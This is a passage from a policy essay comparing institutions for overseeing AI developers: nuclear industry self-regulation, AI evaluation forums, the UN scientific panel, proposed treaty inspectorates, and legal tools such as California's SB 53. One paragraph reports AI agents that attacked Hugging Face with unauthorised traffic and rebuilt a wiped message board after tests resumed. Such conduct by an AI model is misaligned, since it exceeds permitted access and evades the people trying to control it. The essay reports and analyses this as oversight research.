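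These are INPO's own figures, and they do not show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every utility joined, so there were no plants outside the system for comparison. The NRC was also inspecting the plants, and utilities had a financial reason to keep them running. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That is better evidence than the trend alone, but it concerns reliability more directly than the risk of a major accident.

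INPO also had a notable failure. In 2002, more than two decades after INPO's creation, serious corrosion was discovered in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. INPO attributed the problem partly to a poor safety culture at the plant, the sort of weakness its visits should reveal. It then sent recommendations to other plants and says that every American plant has carried them out.

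### The price of secrecy

INPO told GAO that publishing its reports would make utilities less candid and more defensive. A company that expected public criticism might aim only to meet the legal minimum. This is plausible, since an engineer will probably admit more to a visiting colleague than to the public. But outsiders cannot tell whether INPO's ratings are accurate or too lenient.

The secrecy also limited what the public learned from the regulator. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, but the NRC dropped it because INPO sent out its own warning first. Utilities still had to report individual events publicly, but the public did not learn that the NRC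 thought other plants might have the same problem. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had told the industry.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can partly check the work of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Since August 1990, the NRC's resident inspectors have had to read each INPO evaluation of their plant and compare it with the NRC's own findings. The inspectors may not keep the report or base regulatory action on it. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule, which would let officials notice a lenient review without making every admission public.

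This check is useful only if the regulator keeps inspecting for itself, and a private system that works well can weaken public oversight by giving the regulator a reason to inspect less. In 1982 the NRC cut back one series of special inspections because INPO was doing similar work. In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections.

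### Would AI developers accept an INPO?

The utilities founded INPO on the premise that an accident at one plant could ruin all of them. AI developers have some reason to think the same way, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict rules for everyone. But they compete for the same customers, so a rival's accident might also win them business. INPO forbids members to use what they learn for commercial advantage. AI developers would find such a rule harder to trust, because a visiting engineer could learn how a competitor trains its models.

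Even in the nuclear industry, newcomers are hesitant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. Some of the others are years from producing electricity and may join later. Aalo Atomics said it was "too early" to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. If a nuclear start-up waits to see what the regulator will require, a new AI developer would have little reason to volunteer for inspections.

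### Three AI consortia

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The AI Evaluator Forum represents organisations that test AI, and government institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, has more power over its members than any of these three groups has over theirs.

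| | Members | Money | Main work | Power over members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | All US nuclear utilities | Compulsory dues for members | Inspections and ratings | Can press a member's board or suspend the member |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers | Mainly member companies | Reports on practice, research grants | No known power to inspect or penalise |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluation organisations | Unclear | AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations | Evaluators follow the standard voluntarily |
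| International Network | Public bodies from nine countries and the EU | Members' public budgets | Joint tests, guidance on methods | None known; members choose whether to take part |

The two private forums differ on what an evaluator needs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes its members' practices and expressly does not prescribe standards. Developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them, and they provide "only the minimum information necessary". The outsiders may check the developer's tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The report also allows a sufficiently independent internal team to do some of the work it calls third-party assessment.

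AEF-1, which the evaluators published a few months later, is based on what evaluators need. Adan and colleagues summarise its conditions: at least open-ended use of the model and ideally access to its internals, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

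The evaluators' standard, AEF-1, is stronger on independence, but developers control the access it calls for. SecureBio follows the standard and still got only four days with Astra. An evaluator that refuses such terms alone may lose the work to a less demanding competitor, but if all the qualified evaluators in a field refused, a developer that wanted an outside test would probably have to offer more access.

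The Frontier Model Forum has at least funded some outside research. It reported more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025). These grants support AI safety research and do not replace regular reviews of the Forum's members. The Forum acknowledges in its own report that the field still lacks a sustainable way to pay for assessments.

### The governments' network and its guide

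The governments' group began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025, after Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from their own institutes' names, the group took its current name and Britain became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the change as a longer-term shift toward rigorous, comparable measurement, with less emphasis on institutional safety frameworks.

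The new name describes the work reasonably well, since the network had been comparing test methods from the start. Ten members can also agree more easily on how to measure a model than on which models are too dangerous. But the narrower purpose leaves each government to decide how to respond to a bad result.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide of July 2026 is mainly for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. It gives them detailed instructions:

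- *Decide what to measure.* Evaluators should define the ability in question before they run anything, and check that the test measures it and that the model has not already seen the answers.
- *Keep the final questions separate.* They should adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another.
- *Score every model in the same way.* Prompts may differ between models if the aim is to find each model's best performance.
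- *Check the automated grader.* They should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample.
- *Keep full records.* These include the model's version, its answers, the settings and whether its safeguards were on.
- *Report doubts.* Evaluators should state the statistical uncertainty and look for signs that the model cheated or recognised the test.

The rule on separate questions helps evaluators avoid overestimating a model's capabilities. For a set of 200 questions, the guide's rough proportions would allow 4 for a first look, 146 for improving the prompts and 50 for the final result. If an evaluator improved the prompts on all 200 questions and reported the score on the same 200, the prompts might happen to suit those questions, making the model look more capable than it is.

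The guide does not cover how to interpret results. It also sets no rules on who should pay evaluators or what access developers should give them, so an evaluator could follow it while the developer controlled both funding and access. The network plans more guidance, especially on AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members have also published separate advice. Canada's institute wants evaluators to disclose as much as they safely can, while France's advises those with few resources to ask first which decision a test could change.

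### The consortium proposed in 2023

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed bringing developers and outside evaluators into one organisation, which would also coordinate with regulators. They could list only six outside evaluators of such risks, and knew of no partners for four of them. They worried that evaluators were too few and too similar, that they duplicated some work while neglecting other risks, and that competition would lower standards.

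Part of their argument concerned the number of relationships. If every developer, evaluator and regulator deals separately with every member of the other two groups, the number of links is:

links = developers × evaluators + developers × regulators + evaluators × regulators

If 5 developers, 6 evaluators and 10 regulators each dealt directly with every organization in the other two groups, there would be 140 links. Working through a consortium would reduce that to 21, but it would also make the consortium a powerful gatekeeper. Developers who belonged to it could influence which tests it ordered, much as utility executives govern the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

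Three years later, parts of the proposal exist in separate places:

- *Shared methods* exist in the governments' guide and the evaluators' standard.
- *Joint tests* exist among governments. They published three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and Adan and colleagues found no later one.
- *Accreditation* has begun in American state law, but no international body accredits evaluators.
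- *Setting priorities and assigning evaluations* across countries is nobody's job.
- *A coordinated response* to a dangerous finding still depends on separate decisions by companies and governments.

The three consortia do meet. In July 2026, for example, industry and civil society joined the governments' network in Seoul. But meetings cannot achieve the plan's more ambitious aims, which were to assign urgent tests to the best-qualified evaluator and make developers cooperate.

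### Members that cannot run the tests

An international consortium would also have to decide which members run the tests. In the governments' three joint exercises, the lead countries ran the models and built the tools for analysis. In the multilingual exercise of early 2025, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya annotated and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Canada is wealthy, so wealth alone does not explain the division of work. Either country may have chosen its role.

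The division can affect the results. In the exercise on AI agents, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan researchers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but did not control the grader. India, where most speakers of the other two languages live, is not a member of the network.

Adan and colleagues also examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025. They distinguished authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, money and model access it needs. African teams that controlled only the design were at most partly independent. For instance, the Masakhane research community designed a test called Uhura and used it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the community relied on free credits from OpenAI. Another project, IrokoBench, got its computing power from five short-term sources.

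Only two of the twelve projects reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda paid for its computing with a philanthropic grant, and a South African team mostly used its universities' hardware and relied on volunteers. Both cases are encouraging because neither needed much computing power, and Sunbird's study took only about 20 hours of processor time. But twelve projects are a small sample, and because the researchers counted the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, some link between independence and control of resources was inevitable.

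Computing power alone would not be enough. A Barcelona-led study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on one consumer-grade processor, but the African hospitals supplied only the images. To do more, they would have needed staff with the right expertise and a say in the study's design. Access also needs to last, because developers keep changing their models and a team whose credits expire after one project cannot check whether the next version is safer.

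Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no publicly documented dedicated computing power. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint exercise lead at least one part of it and directly receive model access and computing power, under written terms lasting several years. They also propose that each participant be free to publish separately and reuse the tools. The network could apply much of this to its next exercise without a treaty.

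Developers would still control access to unreleased models. None of the five African benchmarking projects had documented access to a model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the decision to release.

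## The UN scientific panel on AI and proposals for a treaty inspectorate

The ten members of the government institutes' network can test models together. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is larger, with 40 members, but has a narrower job. It summarises existing research and cannot inspect anyone. Researchers have proposed international bodies with stronger powers. One would send inspectors into data centres. Another would judge how well each state regulates its own firms and let other states restrict trade with states that fail.

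### The panel's mandate

The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the resolution, the panel is to produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, plus shorter thematic briefs. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but should not tell governments what to do about it.

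The UN Secretary-General invites applications and recommends 40 people for the panel, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The Inquirer reports that two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel. Its members' terms run from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

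The resolution confines the panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It gives members no right to question a company's staff, obtain documents or test a model. It also limits the panel to non-military AI. A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), applied that limit only to the resolution itself, but the final text extends it to the panel's activities.

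The UN supports the panel from its existing budget, and governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during its 2027–28 session, before the first members' terms end. The United States has objected to the panel. Its representative complained that the selection was not transparent and said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel has no authority over AI, but the objection suggests that the United States might also oppose a proposal for inspectors.

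### The preliminary report and its critics

In its preliminary report, published in the summer of 2026, the panel warned that a few firms and advanced economies hold most of the power over AI, and that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that the panel's report did not show that the panel itself was independent.

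The report names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but does not include amounts, conditions or individual members' declarations of interests. The critics say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel, and they do not question the members' integrity. The panel may also have followed its rules, because the resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Among other expert bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a database, while a committee of the IPCC, the UN's climate science body, reviews them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish its members' declarations and adopt rules on when a member must stand aside.

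They also object to how the report handles disagreement. It presents a broad consensus with only a note that "no member endorses every point", so readers cannot tell which points members disputed or why. Forty experts from different fields and regions are bound to disagree, and a government deciding how much to spend on a risk would want to know whether two or twenty members doubted it. This seems the stronger complaint, and the panel could address it without new money or permission.

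Another criticism is that the panel relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and organisations close to them, even though it warns about developers assessing themselves. This is hard to avoid because the panel's mandate does not allow it to produce its own test results, but it could still explain how much it discounts developers' figures.

The critics' article includes no reply from the panel. It discloses that co-author Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea.

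### The comparison with the IPCC

Governments approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line. A government can weaken a sentence it dislikes, but it will then have trouble disowning the finished text. The resolution on the AI panel does not provide for this kind of approval. States can give their views when the co-chairs appear before the General Assembly, up to twice a year. Tucker and colleagues think it is unclear whether governments filter the panel's reports in practice. If they do not, the reports can be blunter than the IPCC's summaries, but governments can more easily ignore reports they did not help word. States would still have influence through appointments, donations and the decision on whether the panel continues.

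The panel published a fairly blunt brief in September 2026 on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After the company wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. It also listed possible responses, including incident reporting and licensed private supervisors. The panel showed that it can work quickly by publishing the brief within about two months of the attack, but it had no right to check OpenAI's records for itself.

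### A treaty with inspectors

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a treaty to halt dangerous AI development. A much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. Under this agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the training of more capable models, possibly for decades. Its inspectors would enforce the ban, whereas AISI and the EU's AI Office assess models that companies intend to sell.

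The draft sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- *Below 10^22 operations*, anyone may train a model without permission.
- *Between 10^22 and 10^24*, the developer must show inspectors its code and data and get approval before it starts.
- *Above 10^24*, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

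Inspectors cannot count operations in a building they do not know about, so each state would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The number 16 comes from a simple calculation:

training time = operations ÷ (chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and a well-run project might achieve half that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24. An undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train a small model, but training a banned one would be impractical.

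Scher and colleagues admit that enforcing this would be difficult. Intelligence agencies can find a site with 100,000 chips from its size and electricity use, and probably one with 10,000. They may miss one with 1,000, and sites with fewer than 100 could be very hard to find.

Better methods would also soon make limits on computing power ineffective on their own. Researchers have estimated that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a legal run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that had previously needed 9 × 10^24. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, its most intrusive feature, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

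### Who would control the inspectors

A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training plans and keep a list of permitted methods. An Executive Council above it would initially consist only of the United States and China. The council would need consensus for any new decision, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

These rules give the two powers good protection from each other. Neither could appoint the technical body's director-general alone. Removal also seems to need consensus, so neither could alone dismiss a director-general for an unwelcome finding. Each could still use its own intelligence services to check the other. A medium-sized training run would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site.

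Other states would get much less. A Brazilian university might need permission from two foreign governments to train a modest model for several weeks, and Brazil would have no vote on the council. The council could add members or invite other states to its discussions, but it would not have to. States outside the treaty could not obtain AI chips from its members. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that it reflects which states lead in AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

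The two vetoes could also paralyse the technical body. The director-general could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council also adopts the budget, so either government could block that too.

### Certifying states instead of firms

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would leave national regulators to inspect firms. The organization would set minimum standards and certify each state that had adopted them in law and could enforce them. A state might, for example, have to license data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips and the training of any model above 10^24 operations. A firm could therefore train such a model under a licence, whereas MIRI's draft would ban it.

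Certified states would penalize uncertified ones by refusing products that relied on their AI, and could also stop selling them chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a government that failed to impose them would risk its own certificate. Without that condition, each government would normally hope that others would bear the cost of punishing an offender. The arrangement could break down if a large market left, because the remaining states would then have less to lose by leaving too.

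The proposal draws on two existing systems:

- *Aviation.* The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for licensing pilots but issues no licences. National authorities do that, and ICAO audits the authorities. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries helped train the country's staff and resolve a significant safety concern. The United States also makes its own assessments of foreign aviation authorities, and airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes there.
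- *Money laundering.* The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, assesses countries' laws and also whether those laws work, using 11 expected outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier, which can be expensive even though the FATF imposes no fine.

Both show that an international body can put pressure on a government without inspecting firms. But while a country can refuse to let an aircraft land, a model can answer questions from abroad over the internet, and a customs officer cannot tell whether a company used one to design a product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

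Another weakness of auditing national AI regulators is that an audit could find good laws and competent staff even if the regulator had missed a dangerous model, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration failed to catch the danger in the Boeing 737 MAX.

### One suspected violation under each design

Suppose a whistleblower reports that a company has secretly connected 10,000 H100s and is training a large model.

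| | MIRI's draft treaty | Trager and colleagues' certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The Coalition Technical Body, through a protected channel | The national regulator, or the international organisation |
| Who investigates | International inspectors, if the Executive Council approves a challenge inspection | The national regulator; the organisation investigates firms only where a state has asked it to |
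| What they look for | An undeclared cluster or a run above 10^24 operations | An unlicensed data centre or training run |
| First consequence | The state must halt the run | The firm faces penalties under national law |
| If the state does nothing | Sanctions, and possibly action by other states to disable the site | The state can lose its certificate and then its access to markets and chips |

By the same calculation, 10,000 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. MIRI's draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, but they would first need the council's approval. The run could be over before they arrived, though they might still prevent further training and secure the finished model.

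Washington and Beijing would probably agree to inspect a site in a small country. But if the site were in China or the United States, the suspected state would have a vote and could apparently block the inspection, because MIRI's draft generally requires the council to act by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A similar rule would make MIRI's draft considerably stronger, though Washington and Beijing might then be less willing to sign.

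Certification would be slower. The national regulator could act within hours, but if it protected the company instead, the organisation would have to show that the state was failing as a regulator. That could take months, and a single violation might not be enough evidence.

### Secrets, security and vetoes

Inspectors who read a company's training code may learn how to build a better model. MIRI's draft requires developers to provide all of their code and data for medium-sized training runs, under supervision, and forbids inspectors to take any storage device away, but inspectors could still remember what they read. The inspectors would also represent the American and Chinese governments, whereas the UN replaced most of its government-paid weapons inspectors in Iraq with its own employees after a spying scandal.

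American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, so rivals can accept inspection. However, inspecting the code used to train an AI model would reveal more sensitive information than counting missiles does.

Certification protects secrets better because a firm would deal mainly with its own government. Some secrets would still leak through the standards. If a laboratory found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, for example, the organisation would need to lower its thresholds, but explaining why might alert the laboratory's competitors. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving its reasons, although other states would then find it less persuasive.

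They also exclude systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. This exclusion would make the proposal easier for governments to accept, but a government that wanted to avoid review could move its most dangerous work into a military programme. MIRI's draft closes this gap by covering training by states as well as companies, but that gives governments a stronger reason to refuse it.

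The leading states would keep their power under either design. MIRI's treaty gives them a formal veto. A certification body could give states with advanced AI industries extra influence on its board, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for states with advanced nuclear technology. Even without a vote, the United States could use its market as leverage. Refusing chips to a small uncertified country would hurt that country, but countries that refused American AI might hurt themselves more than the United States. An AI inspectorate would most need the consent of the states where it had the most to inspect. Nuclear inspection was easier to start because the nuclear powers all wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb, and the treaty did not subject them to the same inspections.

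On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced that the United States and China had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. This resembles the start of the staged plan that Scher and colleagues describe, which begins with transparency and confidence-building measures, but it is still far from admitting each other's inspectors to data centres.

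### A foundation that needs no treaty

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed an independent foundation, perhaps in Sweden, Switzerland or the Netherlands, that could begin without either government. It would judge how AI developers and other organisations publicly answer three questions: who inside the organisation can stop a dangerous project; who outside checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it.

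An adequate answer would have to name a person, give a date and include a number that others could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It would also have to describe a power to stop work that someone had used or tested, or admit that no one had. The foundation would publish each answer, its own judgement and the organisation's response, but would not test models or certify them as safe.

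The term sheet protects the foundation's independence fairly well:

- *Members.* It would have five to seven, serving three-year terms, and none could represent a laboratory or fund under review. Only a majority of the other members could remove one.
- *Money.* Participating laboratories and investors would pay into a common pool. Nobody could contribute more than 20 per cent, and the foundation would need two years of funding before its first judgement.
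- *Publication.* The organisation under review would see the judgement in advance but could not change it.

The cap means the foundation would need at least five contributors. It might struggle to find five among the leading developers alone, which is a good reason to include investors. The voluntary levy is a bigger problem, because a developer that expected a bad judgement could decline to pay, though the foundation could still list that developer as not having answered.

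No state could veto such a body, and developers would not have to reveal how their models work. But the foundation would learn only what developers chose to tell it. A company could name a responsible executive and describe a test of its stop procedure while hiding a dangerous result. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that stronger supervision would eventually need contracts and then laws. Three of the four also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, and might benefit if their proposal created demand for those tools.

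The foundation would cost little to try. If no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years, it would announce this and dissolve.

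## How review of firms differs from review of states

A court can order a company to hand over its files, while hardly anyone can order a government to admit inspectors. This may make AI developers easier to review than states, but an evaluator must rely on a regulator or court to compel a company, and a large company may have good lawyers and the support of a government.

### Consent, money and secrets

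States usually agree to be reviewed and help write the rules, and a government that dislikes a treaty can refuse to join or withdraw. A company is bound by the law of any country where it does business, though it can keep a product off that market, lobby the legislature or sue.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). Both sides then asked the court to pause the case, and the court suspended enforcement of the law 18 days after xAI sued. In May Colorado replaced the law with a more limited one. The lawsuit may have contributed little to that change, since legislators had already postponed the law in order to rewrite it. But a state under treaty review could hardly expect a judge to suspend the treaty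 so quickly.

Companies can also hope that a higher level of government will override a law they dislike, whereas countries have no higher legislature to turn to. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies that month to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would require outside assessments of large developers, could also displace state rules. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its authors, said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By the end of November 2026, Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame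 and colleagues, 2026).

States normally pay for reviews through a shared budget, so a reviewer does not lose a fee by criticising one of them. A large contributor can still withhold its share, however. Firms often pay their reviewers directly, and this arrangement encouraged false reports in Gujarat.

Governments that want to limit inspections cite sovereignty and national security, while companies cite trade secrets, contracts and sometimes competition law, which can restrict what rivals tell one another or whether they may jointly delay a product. A court can examine a company's claim in private and reject it. Legislators can also set conditions for secrecy in advance. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers of frontier models redact the safety documents they have to publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows and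 keep the full text for five years. An investigator with legal powers could therefore check later whether a redaction was proper. The permitted grounds include US national security, so companies can sometimes use a government's reason for secrecy as well as their own.

An adverse finding can damage a state's reputation or deprive it of a treaty's benefits. A company can lose customers or access to a market, or be sued, and its investors may react within days. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost about $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned in November 2026. Because a scandal caused that fall, it shows how fast investors can move but not how they would respond to a bad evaluation. A company with this much to lose has equally strong reasons to fix a fault quickly and to keep it secret.

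### Regulator, intermediary and target

Abbott and Levi-Faur (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, written with Duncan Snidal, describe regulation as a relationship among three parties:

regulator → intermediary → target

The regulator makes the rules, and the target has to follow them. The intermediary works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to change what the target does. Regulators use intermediaries to get something they lack, such as staff in the right place, specialist knowledge, independence or the trust of the people concerned.

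An auditor under the Illinois AI law is an intermediary in this sense. The legislature is the main rule-maker, the developer is the target, and the law entitles the auditor to see confidential documents. If Illinois repealed the law, an equally skilled auditor would need the developer's permission to see them. Evaluators of firms usually get their authority from a rule-maker in this way.

Bodies that review firms can have some authority without legal backing. Credit rating agencies influenced investors through their reputation, but their ratings gained legal force only when regulators wrote them into rules. METR also has a reputation, and Anthropic gave it access without being legally required to. But a company that dislikes METR's findings can legally end the arrangement.

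Reviewers of states also borrow their authority, but from the states they review. The members of a weapons treaty collectively act as the regulator, and because any of them may be inspected, they have good reason to keep the inspectors weak. A legislature that regulates AI developers is not itself audited, so it lacks this reason to weaken the auditors. This separation is an advantage of reviewing firms, although industry bodies such as the nuclear operators' institute give it up.

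The model also shows that influence can corrupt a review in several directions. A company may dominate the regulator, or it may dominate the evaluator, which is easiest when it can choose among several evaluators. Evaluators may persuade the regulator to require whatever they sell. Inspection firms, for example, lobby for rules that favor checking documents over visiting sites, because checking documents is cheaper. AI auditors could lobby for compliance paperwork in the same way. A regulator may also dominate the evaluator, as the American government did when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. *Enriching the RIT framework*, a follow-up by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, stresses how much depends on who selects the intermediary and how.

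### A worked example: one finding, three procedures

In this invented case, a model's owner has declared that its safeguards stop at least 99 of 100 attempts to get help with attacking hospital networks. Evaluators make 100 attempts, and 30 succeed. In the first of three versions, the owner is a government laboratory whose state has joined an imaginary treaty modelled on existing ones. In the other two, it is a company that sells the model in Europe.

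| | State, under a treaty | Developer, under the EU's AI Act | Developer, under a private agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The treaty's secretariat informs the government | The Commission sends its preliminary findings | The evaluator tells the company |
| Reply | Diplomats dispute the method or offer another visit | The company has at least 21 days to answer before a fine | The contract may or may not set a deadline |
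| Publication | The treaty's rules decide, and other members normally see the result | The Commission decides what to publish | The evaluator publishes what the contract allows |
| Appeal | The members vote, or the case goes to an international court if they have accepted its jurisdiction | The company can go to the EU's courts | The evaluator or the company can complain in public |
| Sanction | Loss of votes or treaty benefits | A fine, or restriction or withdrawal of the model | None, unless customers or investors react |

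The state appeals to other governments, which may be its allies or rivals and may care more about the precedent than about the 30 successful attempts. The company appeals to judges, who will ask whether the Commission followed the rules and whether the evidence supports its decision. The evaluators therefore need to have kept their prompts, the model's answers and a record of which version they tested, because a finding that would persuade other researchers might still fail in court if nobody can reproduce it.

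A company can also change its product during the case. Suppose it installs a new filter on the tenth day, and the evaluators then succeed only twice in 100 attempts. The company has still missed its own target, but the Commission might accept a binding promise of further repairs and close the case. Hospitals would be safer, but the public might never learn how wrong the original claim was.

The finding has no automatic legal effect under the private agreement, but it could affect a developer's liability in California. Senate Bill 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers can be fined up to $1 million for doing so. The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the hospital flaw was serious enough to count as a catastrophic risk, a developer that repeated the 99 per cent claim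 after reading the evaluators' report would have trouble relying on that exception.

### Few developers, with governments as customers

Inspectors can check a state's account against satellite images, trade records and other governments' intelligence. An evaluator of a frontier AI developer has fewer independent sources, because a few companies hold most of the information about how frontier models work. Rival developers have the expertise to check one another's claims, but they also have a commercial reason to find fault.

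AI companies also hire many of the people who might evaluate them. An AI researcher who offends three or four developers may lose a large part of the job market, whereas a lawyer who criticises one country's labour code can still work almost anywhere else. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of confirming tests that the company selected, but a researcher who hopes to work for that company may still choose lenient criteria.

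Governments often need these companies too. In May 2026, the US Defense Department announced deals with eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to use their AI on classified networks (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed their testing agreements with CAISI the same month. A government that relies on a model has good reason to want it tested properly, but also has a reason to avoid a public finding that would make the model hard to keep using.

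California's AI safety law, Senate Bill 53, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body. If a military contract barred a company from disclosing something that the law required it to publish, the contract would apparently prevail.

Nvidia is not a frontier developer in the sense used here, but its recent history suggests how much protection a valued company can get. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, over suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case moved to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the order of events does not prove that the lawyers caused the transfer. The president supported Nvidia more openly when he lobbied its board to reinstate its chief executive, which the board did 11 days after the executive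 resigned.

### Protection for staff who talk to evaluators

A company's employees often know which document an evaluator should ask for or which test quietly failed, but they may fear losing their jobs if they speak up. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say the company punished them partly for working with outsiders. OpenAI denies this.

Senate Bill 53 protects these employees only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. The law protects such "covered employees" when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of its transparency rules, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Outside evaluators are not on the list, so an engineer who tells METR about a disabled monitoring system would not get this protection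 for doing so, but could get it by telling the Attorney General.

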